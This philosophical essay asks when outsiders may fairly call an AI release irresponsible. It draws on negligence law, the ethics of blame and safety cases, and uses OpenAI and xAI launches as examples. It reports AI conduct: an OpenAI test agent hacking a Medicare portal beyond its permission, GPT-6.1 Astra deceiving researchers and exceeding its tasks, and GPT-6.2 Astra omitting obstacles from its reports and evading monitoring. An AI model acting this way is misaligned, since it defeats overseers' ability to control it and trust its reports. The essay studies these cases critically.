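Richard De George, who wrote on whistleblowing in the early 1980s, thought that an engineer may go public if a product threatens serious harm and her superiors have done nothing after she has tried every channel inside the company. She is obliged to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that doing so will prevent the harm. Many staff at AI laboratories doubted that it would. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote a report for the US State Department, told TIME in 2024 (*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*) that employees who confided in him expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they spoke out. That is a respectable reason for silence, but it can justify silence indefinitely, so someone who stays for the sake of her influence ought to be able to name something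 she has used it for.

### The unreported break-in at Medicare

A developer's duties begin before a launch. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct an incident involving an unreleased OpenAI agent. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing the agent and had told it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it, the company emailed the Medicare agency's inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public.

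OpenAI's late report was a separate wrong from the break-in. Whether the company was at fault for the break-in depends on how it confined the agent and what it could have foreseen. It should have called the agency in August even if nobody could have foreseen the break-in, and a call then would not have made the break-in any more acceptable. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the two separately. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he expressed extreme concern about the incident itself, then complained about the delay and called the manner of the notification unacceptable.

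At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as conceding that "it is better to inform even with partial information." KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts. Staff still failed to report it in time, but if his account is right, they were slow and misjudged whom to tell, which is less blameworthy than hiding the breach.

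OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and nothing suggests that the delay hurt anyone. But for those weeks the agency couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. OpenAI's knowledge was therefore enough to create the duty, even without a professional code or a statute. The company has since been quicker, notifying New South Wales within 48 hours after an agent got into a state government system.

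The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office didn't hear of the email until nine days after it was sent. A duty to report does little good unless someone has a duty to read the reports and pass them on, but OpenAI could have foreseen that a public inbox was a poor place to send this message.

### A job without a licence

Critics of the role view can fairly say that software development is not a profession like medicine, with settled duties and a body that can bar people from practising. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, calling it premature. The council that sets American engineering examinations introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Codes of ethics may also have little effect on developers' decisions. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill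 (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical decisions to make, and found no significant difference between those who had seen the ACM code and those who had not.

This is a serious problem for Davis, who bases an engineer's duties on a convention that engineers actually share. If few developers accept the convention, few can complain that a colleague has taken unfair advantage of them. It matters much less for duties that come from knowledge, reliance or promises. A babysitter has no licence, but she clearly does wrong if she leaves the baby alone. Widespread neglect of a code also does not show that its requirements are mistaken, just as widespread speeding does not show that speed limits are mistaken.

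The objection does hold for the finer details. No professional code will specify whether a developer should test a new model for three weeks or ten. A critic who thinks three weeks was too short can't just cite the duties of the role, and has to argue from the size of the danger and the downsides of waiting, as in the earlier example of the email assistant.

### When the role requires something wrong

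A role can also demand what morality forbids. Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the Revolution and killed whomever each government condemned. Sanson could say that he did his job with great professional care, but Applbaum denies that a role can by itself make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. In a related argument against Hardimon, A. John Simmons wrote in 1996 that whether people have a moral obligation to perform the tasks an institution assigns them depends on something outside the institution. A concentration camp guard, for example, has no moral obligation to carry out his assigned tasks.

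Defenders of the role view should accept that role duties bind only within limits that the rest of morality sets, and that meeting all of them doesn't make a release permissible. A firm might sell a secret police force a program for tracking dissidents. It could test the program thoroughly, disclose its error rates, monitor its performance, report every fault and withdraw any version that misidentified people. The release would still be wrong, and the firm's diligence would make it worse, because a reliable program would catch more dissidents.

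Morality can also require someone to break a duty of her role. An engineer at that firm has promised to keep its business confidential, and at most companies she should keep that promise. But here she ought to warn the people on the list if she can do it safely, and her employer could not legitimately complain.

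## The view that "irresponsible" requires the full context

A water company adds a new chemical to a town's supply against the advice of two of its own chemists, and the local newspaper calls the decision irresponsible. A week later the town learns that a parasite the usual treatment doesn't kill had got into the reservoir. The two chemists had wanted to shut off the water instead, which would have closed the hospital. Everything the newspaper reported about the chemical was true, but calling the decision irresponsible was unfair to the company.

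Someone who generalizes from cases like this will say that outsiders should not call a release irresponsible until they know its context. They need to know what else the developer could have done, how much good the product does, what safeguards it has, what the tests showed and what constraints the developer faced, including pressure from competitors. This view limits only condemnation, so outsiders can still call a product dangerous, refuse to buy it or demand the test results.

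### A word that describes and condemns

"Irresponsible" is what philosophers call a thick term. Thick words, such as "cruel" and "generous", describe an act as well as evaluate it, whereas thin words, such as "wrong", evaluate it but describe very little about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling a release irresponsible condemns it, but a release can be bad without being irresponsible, as when a studio puts out a dull game.

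How much a critic needs to know before calling a release irresponsible depends on what the word describes. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. "Irresponsible" may not follow from a short description in the same way. Outsiders can often confirm from published facts that a release exposes strangers to serious danger without thorough testing. But the same is true when a health service hands out a barely tested vaccine in the first week of a deadly epidemic, which may be the responsible thing to do.

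Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyze "courageous" as meaning that an act is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm to himself for the sake of goods greater than that harm. Nobody can tell which acts fit this description without judging which goods are worth the risk. A parallel analysis of "irresponsible" would be that an act is bad because the agent exposes others to a danger that the reasons for the act do not warrant.

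Ordinary speech supports this analysis. "The remark was rude, but she was right to make it" makes sense, and so does "The release was dangerous, but the company was right to go ahead." But "The release was irresponsible, but the company was right to go ahead" sounds close to a contradiction, while "irresponsible but forgivable" is fine. So someone who calls a release irresponsible seems to assert that the developer had no adequate justification, while leaving open whether it had an excuse. There are apparent exceptions, such as a woman who gives up a steady job to sail round the world and calls this irresponsible and the best thing she ever did. But she was risking her own savings, and she may only mean that her parents would call it irresponsible.

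In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen argues that speakers who use thick words normally take the evaluation for granted rather than assert it. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, but they are just as reluctant to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. This would be puzzling if the approval were simply part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, because a question doesn't assert it. Most philosophers still place the evaluation in the word's meaning. The dispute makes little difference to critics of a release. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a view like Väyrynen's can allow a judgement about which goods matter to be part of a word's literal meaning. A critic who calls a release irresponsible might then take its badness for granted, but she would still be asserting that the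 reasons did not warrant the danger, and she would be mistaken if the company had good enough reasons.

A critic who calls a release irresponsible is therefore claiming that it had no adequate justification. How hard she has to look for one first depends on the case. Nobody needs to read a toymaker's accounts to know that it had no adequate reason to put lead paint on rattles. But the water company could easily have had a good reason, and the newspaper had not looked for one.

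### What the law counts as fault

Legal definitions of fault also refer to the reasons for taking a risk. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk." The disregard must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the nature and purpose of the person's conduct and "the circumstances known to him." A negligent person is not aware of such a risk but should be.

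The justification is thus part of the definition, so the size of the danger alone cannot establish recklessness. In an example from the code's reporter, quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, a surgeon performs an operation that she knows will very probably kill the patient, because she reasonably believes that he has no safer option. She is not reckless, even though she has created a very large risk.

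The words "known to him" also limit what counts as context. Suppose a company sells a car seat it knows is faulty, and later discovers that the only alternative on the market was worse. The discovery may reassure parents, but it doesn't make the company's conduct any less reckless, because nobody there knew about it when they sold the seat.

Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, expressed the same idea as a formula. He wrote that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on the probability *P* of an accident, the gravity *L* of the resulting loss and the burden *B* of the precaution. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. The case concerned a barge, the Anna C, which broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank. The man who looked after her had been ashore for 21 hours, and nearby tugs could have kept her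 afloat if someone aboard had raised the alarm. Hand held that she should have had someone aboard in working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and crews were moving barges in a hurry, but he did not conclude that a barge must always have someone aboard.

Under the formula, two releases with the same danger can deserve different verdicts. Suppose a firm sells a program that controls the heating in old people's homes. In each home, the program has a 1 in 500 chance every winter of shutting off the heat on a freezing night, which would do $5 million of harm. *P* × *L* is therefore 0.002 × $5,000,000 = $10,000. A backup thermostat would prevent the harm in a modern building, but in an older one the owner would have to rewire the building for the thermostat to work. All the figures in the table are for one winter.

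| Home | Expected harm | Cost of preventing it | Fuel saved by the program | Verdict under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern building | $10,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 | Negligent to install the program without a thermostat |
| Old building | $10,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | Not negligent |
| Old building with cheap fuel | $10,000 | $25,000 | $4,000 | Negligent to install the program at all |

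In the third home the firm could have prevented the harm by leaving the old controls in place, which would have cost only $4,000 in fuel. A reporter who discovered the 1 in 500 risk would find the same danger to residents in all three homes. She would have to know about the wiring and the price of fuel to tell the cases apart.

The example also leaves out that the owner saves the money on fuel while the residents risk freezing. On Frick's or Hansson's view of risk, that distribution matters, so the reporter has one more thing to find out. But it doesn't follow from the law that she must find out everything before she writes. A court can order the firm to hand over its invoices, and it can imprison people or make them pay. She can do neither, so it isn't obvious that she should have to meet the same standard.

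### How sure a blamer must be

Coates (2016), in *The Epistemic Norm of Blame*, argues that it is inappropriate to blame people unless it is reasonable to believe that they are morally responsible for what they did. His first premise is that people should assert only what it is reasonable to believe. His second is that a similar rule applies to what people imply without asserting. Someone who shouts "You jerk!" at a driver may not have asserted anything, but has implied that the driver is at fault, and so needs reasonable grounds for thinking so. Coates acknowledges that both premises are controversial.

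Kelp (2019), in *The Knowledge Norm of Blaming*, proposes that one may blame a person for an act only if one knows that it was wrong. He points out that "I blame you for that, but I don't know that it was wrong" sounds absurd, and that it is always fair to ask someone who blames, "How do you know it was wrong?" He also uses L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo at which 999 of the 1,000 spectators climbed the fence without paying. Any given spectator is 99.9 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, but it would still be wrong to pick one and blame her on that basis. Kelp concludes that if evidence of this kind shows that people should assert only what they know, which many philosophers deny, it also shows that they should blame someone for an act only if they know it was wrong.

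Buchak draws a different lesson from such cases in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, arguing that blame depends on whether one believes the person did it. Suppose somebody steals a phone from a room containing one man and one woman, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that the man took it is about 91 per cent, but for Buchak a statistic about men doesn't justify believing that he did, however high the probability. A witness who saw him pocket the phone could justify that belief, even if she were only 91 per cent reliable.

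This is useful for judging technology companies, because much suspicion of them rests on their industry's record. Suppose 19 of the last 20 firms to launch an AI product skipped an important test. A hospital may rely on that figure in deciding not to buy the next product, but a columnist should not cite it as proof that the next firm skipped the test. She needs evidence about that firm, such as a log with a missing entry or testimony from an engineer who was there.

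Coates and Kelp disagree about a columnist who has such evidence but is unlucky. If a rival forged the log, she reasonably believed, but did not know, that the firm was at fault, so Coates's norm permits her to blame the firm and Kelp's does not. Coates's norm is the better guide here because the columnist was as careful as anyone could ask, though she owes the firm a correction. Kelp's norm is also too lenient in one respect, because a person can know that a release was wrong without having any idea whether the developer had an excuse. Neither norm requires the confidence about other people's minds that Rosen thinks nobody can have.

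A critic who calls a release irresponsible is asserting that it lacked an adequate justification, so a norm of assertion applies to her even if she says she is only describing the release and not blaming anyone.

Outsiders have a further reason to be careful. *Situational dependence and blame's arrow* (2024) argues that people violate two norms of blame in fairly systematic ways. Their belief that someone is blameworthy should meet some standard of evidence, and their blame should be in proportion to how blameworthy the person is. People fall short partly because circumstances can excuse, and psychologists have long found that observers underestimate circumstances. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real opinions. Even readers who knew that the writer had been assigned a side took the essay as a sign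 of what he believed. Someone who reads about a hasty launch may make the same mistake about the executive who approved it.

### GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders had a chance to test this view in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, announced that the model was OpenAI's first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organizations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the coming days. It restricted the strongest cyber functions.

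Defenders of the full-context view are right that nobody should have judged the release without knowing about the restrictions. The rating describes the model's capabilities, but which of those a customer can use depends on the restrictions. A critic who had heard only about the rating could have said that OpenAI sold a product it had declared critically dangerous.

The test results were harder to interpret because they conflicted. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test based on that incident, which measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra never did, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. But according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1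 Astra launch over safety flaws*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra spontaneously launched simulated cyberattacks at higher rates than its predecessors. An observer who had seen only one of these results would have been too confident, whichever one it was.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. It covers attempts to get round the safeguards and includes tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

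On 28 September, the company cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before its annual developer conference. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. The Citizen quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it told users what it had done. The Citizen also seems to have attributed the UK institute's result to GPT-6.1 Astra, although the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra. An outsider could easily make this mistake, and it would lead readers to judge the wrong release.

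Many people would call the cancellation responsible, though outsiders did not know exactly where the bar was or by how much the model had missed it. If condemning a release requires the full context, praising a company for withholding one should too. A developer that welcomes praise for its caution therefore can't consistently tell critics that they know too little to judge it.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and also rated it High for its ability to advance AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work, and better at evading some monitoring. Since OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how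 it reported its work, an outsider might suspect that the company had lowered its standards. Checking this would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, not with GPT-6 Astra.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting the High rating and for reporting plainly that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But thezvi was alarmed that the model had become better at evading monitoring, saw no sign of a plan to fix this, and did not expect OpenAI's extra monitoring and checks to be enough "if it mattered most." Then in December the UK institute published results from its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks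 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

| New fact | Judgement that changed | Judgement that did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Further tests of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI went from saying that the model might be Critical to saying that it was. | OpenAI still planned to release it. |
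| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in internal tests | OpenAI decided not to release it in October. | OpenAI went on selling GPT-6 Astra. |
| The system card reported GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating and weaker resistance to jailbreaks | thezvi gave OpenAI credit for candour. | thezvi still doubted the safeguards. |
| Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy | The UK institute raised its estimate of what they can do, and Britain's cyber security agency called risk analyses from 2025 or earlier outdated. | The institute had switched off the public safeguards, so the result does not show whether they work. |

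These changes came from a few facts about what the models could do and how they behaved. Outsiders also had plenty of information about benefits. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Such benefits count in favour of a release. But a critic can't weigh them against the danger without some idea of how often people get round the safeguards, which a test of professional work doesn't measure.

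### Secretive developers

The main objection to requiring the full context is that no outsider ever has it. Suppose two firms sell the same baby monitor with the same security flaw. One publishes the test that revealed the flaw and explains why it decided to sell the monitor anyway. The other publishes nothing. Critics who follow the rule can call the first firm irresponsible if its explanation is bad, but they can't say the same of the second. The rule therefore rewards the firm that hides more and gives the first firm a reason to disclose less at its next launch.

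Insiders often lack the full context too. The NASA officials who gave the final order to launch Challenger had not heard about the engineers' objections. If using the word "irresponsible" required knowing everything, nobody could ever use it, and historians could not apply it to a reckless war until every archive had opened.

Defenders of the view can reply that they meant only the relevant context. A fact is relevant if learning it could change the verdict. Suppose a critic knows that the heating program causes $10,000 of expected harm each winter in a modern building, and that backup thermostats cost between $1,000 and $3,000. She doesn't need the exact price, because the firm is negligent at any price in that range. The wiring is relevant, because it could raise the cost of prevention to $25,000. This reply answers much of the objection, because people can often learn a few important facts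 about a product even when they can't read the developer's emails.

The reply also raises the question of who decides what is relevant. If the developer decides, the reply achieves nothing, because any company can say it has important reasons it can't share. If the critic decides, she can ignore whatever doesn't suit her. In American federal courts, evidence is relevant under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and a judge, rather than either party, applies this test.

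Critics of a release have no judge to rule on which facts are relevant, but they can state the standard they are applying, and others can then argue about which facts bear on it. Someone who applies Hand's formula has to consider the cost of precautions and the benefits of the product, but can mostly ignore both when complaining that a company misled its customers. People with different moral views will sometimes disagree about what is relevant. A critic who cares about how risk is distributed will ask who lives under the drones, while one who only adds up benefits and harms may see no reason to.

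A developer's explanation of its conduct can also be evidence. In the barge case, the man who should have been aboard lied to the court about where he had been, and Hand took the lie as a sign that the man had no excuse for being away.

Some relevant facts should stay secret. If OpenAI published every trick that defeats Astra's safeguards, it would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But it could show the evidence to an independent evaluator, who could then tell the public how well the safeguards hold without describing the tricks. By Coates's standard, outsiders could reasonably rely on that report. If a developer refuses to let an independent evaluator see the evidence, outsiders have only its word that the undisclosed facts would clear it.

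## The view that a verdict can come first and the developer must answer it

The newspaper that condemned the water company should have phoned it first. Suppose a reporter had phoned and the company had refused to say why it overruled its two chemists. The paper could then fairly have called the decision irresponsible that evening, even though it knew nothing about the parasite. When the town learned the reason a week later, the paper would have had to retract that judgment.

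A judgement like this is a presumptive verdict, which the critic should withdraw if the developer gives a good answer. People who defend such verdicts can accept that "irresponsible" implies that a release had no adequate justification. They deny that a critic must rule out every justification before she uses the word. The developer decided to put other people in danger and knows why it did so. It can usually find a test log in an afternoon, whereas an outsider might need a lawsuit to see one. Meanwhile, the people in danger have to decide what to do with the facts they have.

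### A dented car

In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff imagines telling you that he drove into your parked car and badly damaged it. You wouldn't blame him straight away, but you would expect an explanation, and you could criticize him if he shrugged and walked off. He might say that he swerved to avoid a small boy, or that his steering failed although he had looked after his car properly. But if he says that he wasn't paying attention, or that he swerved to avoid a snail, you may blame him.

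Duff uses the example to separate being responsible from being liable. In his sense, a person is responsible for something if she has to answer for it. She is liable, meaning open to blame or, in court, to conviction, if she has no good answer. Responsibility creates a presumption of liability, which a good answer defeats. The driver who swerved to avoid the boy and the driver whose steering failed both admit that they hit the car, and both must account for it. A driver could deny responsibility altogether only if somebody else had hit the car, or if an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel.

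Duff argues in *Excuses, Moral and Legal* that people must answer for harm they cause even when they were not at fault. His examples concern harm that has already happened, but exposing people to serious danger also does something to them, as the parents beside the fireworks warehouse would insist. The developer should therefore have to answer for a dangerous release even if it has hurt nobody. Otherwise nobody could demand an explanation until after an accident.

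W. D. Ross drew a related distinction in *The Right and the Good* (1930) between considerations for or against an act and a final verdict on it. He called these considerations prima facie duties, which include keeping promises and not harming people. In one of his examples, a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose ought to break the promise if he must do so to prevent a serious accident. The promise still counts, and he should make it up to his friend. Ross regretted the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests that the duty may turn out to be an illusion.

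Unlike a consideration of Ross's sort, a presumptive verdict can turn out to have no basis. If a log shows that a company ran the test that critics accused it of skipping, the charge is baseless. If the company skipped the test for a good reason, the verdict no longer holds, but the consideration against skipping it remains, and the company may owe its customers a warning and a late test. A single consideration of this sort is also not enough to support a verdict, because a critic needs facts that would normally settle the matter.

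### An insulin pump

A hypothetical app adjusts diabetics' insulin pumps while they sleep. A former employee shows a reporter that the company never tested what happens on the night the clocks go back, when the app might give the same dose twice, which can kill. The company also cannot switch the app off remotely.

Before condemning the release, the reporter should establish that it posed a serious hazard the company could foresee, and that the company skipped or concealed a test for that hazard or had no plan for a failure. Together, these facts leave little room for an innocent explanation. The hazard alone isn't enough, because insulin is dangerous however carefully a company supplies it, and neither is a skipped test if the worst that could happen is that the screen shows the wrong month.

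The reporter has to prove the facts herself. She should then put them to the company and give it time to reply. That might be an hour if the clocks go back tonight, or a fortnight if they don't go back until the autumn. After that, the company owes her evidence.

| The company's reply | What it amounts to | What happens to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "An outside laboratory ran that test in March. Here is its report." | Denial | It falls, and the reporter owes a correction. |
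| "The old version was giving double doses every night. We had to replace it before we could finish testing." | Justification | The release was permissible, but the company should run the test now and warn patients. |
| "Our engineer had been awake for 40 hours restoring pumps after a flood, and he misread the checklist." | Excuse | The release was still wrong. The engineer deserves little or no blame. |
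| "No other company tests for this." | An appeal to custom | It stands. |
| "We take safety very seriously." | No answer | It stands. |

Some excuses defeat only the part of the verdict that blames somebody, and they may not cover everyone. The managers who let an engineer work for 40 hours still have to answer for that. Other excuses also remove the wrong. If a laboratory had forged the test report and the company had no reason to suspect it, the release was not wrong on the prospective view. Duff says much the same about a guest who breaks a vase he could not have known was there.

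Once the company has produced evidence, the reporter has to rebut it or withdraw. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* explains that criminal trials work similarly. A defendant charged with wounding need only produce some evidence that he acted in self-defence, and the prosecution must then prove that he did not. A critic can reasonably ask for more than a hint of evidence from a company that holds all the documents.

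How strongly a company's silence counts against it depends on how often companies with a good answer give it. Suppose that 200 companies face a charge like the reporter's and that half of them have a good answer. Within a month, 80 of those 100 give their answer and 20 stay silent, while 10 of the 100 with no good answer produce something convincing anyway and 90 stay silent. A silent company then has a 20 in 110 chance of having a good answer, or about 18 per cent. But if fear of lawsuits keeps 70 of the companies with a good answer silent, the chance rises to 70 in 160, or about 44 per cent. Silence can strengthen a charge that already has facts behind it, but it can't replace those facts, because then anyone could convict a company by asking a question it would refuse to answer.

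### Unsafe food, missing lights and a gale

Courts in several areas of law presume fault and require the defendant to answer. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, prosecutors need only prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food. She can avoid conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Many lawyers dislike such rules because they seem to abandon the presumption of innocence. Duff thinks these rules follow ordinary morality more closely than the usual criminal procedure does, though he allows that the threat of punishment may justify greater caution. A critic of a release can't punish anyone, so she has less reason than a prosecutor to prove fault before demanding an answer.

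Duarte D'Almeida, in *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong*, objects that Duff misdescribes how criminal law distinguishes offences from defences. If he is right, lawyers need another account of which facts belong to the charge and which to the answer. Critics of a release do not need one, since they can ask which facts the developer is better placed to prove.

In many American states, breaking a safety law is negligence in itself. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the legally required lights died in a collision with a car. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence, not merely evidence of it. The same court accepted an excuse in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), where a woman and her brother had walked on the wrong side of a highway because the traffic on the legal side was much heavier.

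The law must also have been meant to prevent the harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored a rule that required pens for livestock, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost his claim because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading. For the same reason, a critic who finds that a developer broke a rule should check what harm the rule was meant to prevent.

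The insulin company's remark that nobody else tests for clock changes would have failed as a defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, had lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, their crews could have heard the storm warnings. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the tugs were at fault even though going without a receiver was common practice, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. Judge Learned Hand, who later decided the case of the Anna C, wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

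Custom still has some value as evidence. A developer that omits a precaution its competitors take has more to explain, because they have shown that the precaution is feasible. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already carry weight in American negligence cases.

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. The EU adopted the directive in 2024. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A court can order disclosure once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court also presumes a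 defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the sort of harm she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

### Compensation without an accusation

A court can find a product defective under the directive without finding anyone at fault. Suppose the insulin app has a million users and a rare defect puts five of them in hospital each year, at a cost of $2 million each. The company can cover the $10 million by charging every user $10 a year, whereas none of the five could easily pay $2 million. The patients can get their money without showing that an engineer was careless, and before anyone settles whether the company had an excuse.

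The directive has limits. A maker can avoid paying if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove that defence. The directive also compensates only individuals. In early 2025 the EU abandoned a companion proposal on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier to bring.

No compensation scheme could cover the largest disasters. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry pays for an accident at the maximum its insurance can cover. Kierans and colleagues say that this gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the damage. If an AI system caused an epidemic, no insurer could pay for it, and money could not help the people who died. The people at risk therefore have reason to demand answers before the release, even where the law guarantees them payment afterwards.

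### Developers who have to go first

Some American states now make developers supply information before anyone accuses them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model by its release date, including a summary of their risk assessments. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois legislators have considered requiring outside audits as well.

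These laws make the critic's first step easier because she no longer has to guess what a missing report means. Failing to publish one is itself a breach. The laws don't set a required level of safety, and a company could comply with California's law by publishing an alarming report on time. An audit addresses a different weakness, which is that only someone with access to the company can compare its report with the test logs.

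A safety case requires more of the developer than a report does. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the insulin app, the main claim might be that it will never give a fatal dose. To support this, the company could argue that the pump will not deliver any dose above a fixed limit, that the limit is safe for every registered patient, and that the app cannot change it. Each step would need its own test results, and a sceptical reader could look for the weakest step. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators. Operators had to show that their platforms were safe, just as Boisjoly had expected those who wanted to launch Challenger to show that it was safe to launch.

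Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They suggested a developer could argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one. Later, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had earned trust.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. An AI company that writes its own safety case the week before a launch will be tempted to make the same assumption about its system, so someone with no stake in the launch needs to read the case.

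In September 2026 OpenAI called for a rule requiring developers to produce safety cases. A company that supports such a rule has accepted that it should have to argue that its systems are safe before anyone proves harm, so it has little reason to object if a critic asks for that argument before the rule exists.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its language model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier version of its chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) reported that Musk and his team did not mention this during their hour-long presentation. Willison noted that the new model came without a model card, also known as a system card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and safety tests.

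Within days, researchers at rival companies condemned xAI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that "the way safety was handled is completely irresponsible." Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch the model without documenting any safety tests.

They knew that xAI had published no report, a fact anyone could check, and that it had promised to be more open. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI and other companies committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to being open about their models' capabilities and their risk assessments. Barak added that the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. An anonymous researcher who had tested Grok 4 reported that it had no meaningful safeguards.

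They did not know whether xAI had tested the model. Barak wrote only that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Marks went further, and Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, quotes him as saying that other companies at least do something to assess safety before deployment and document what they find, and that "xAI does not." Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

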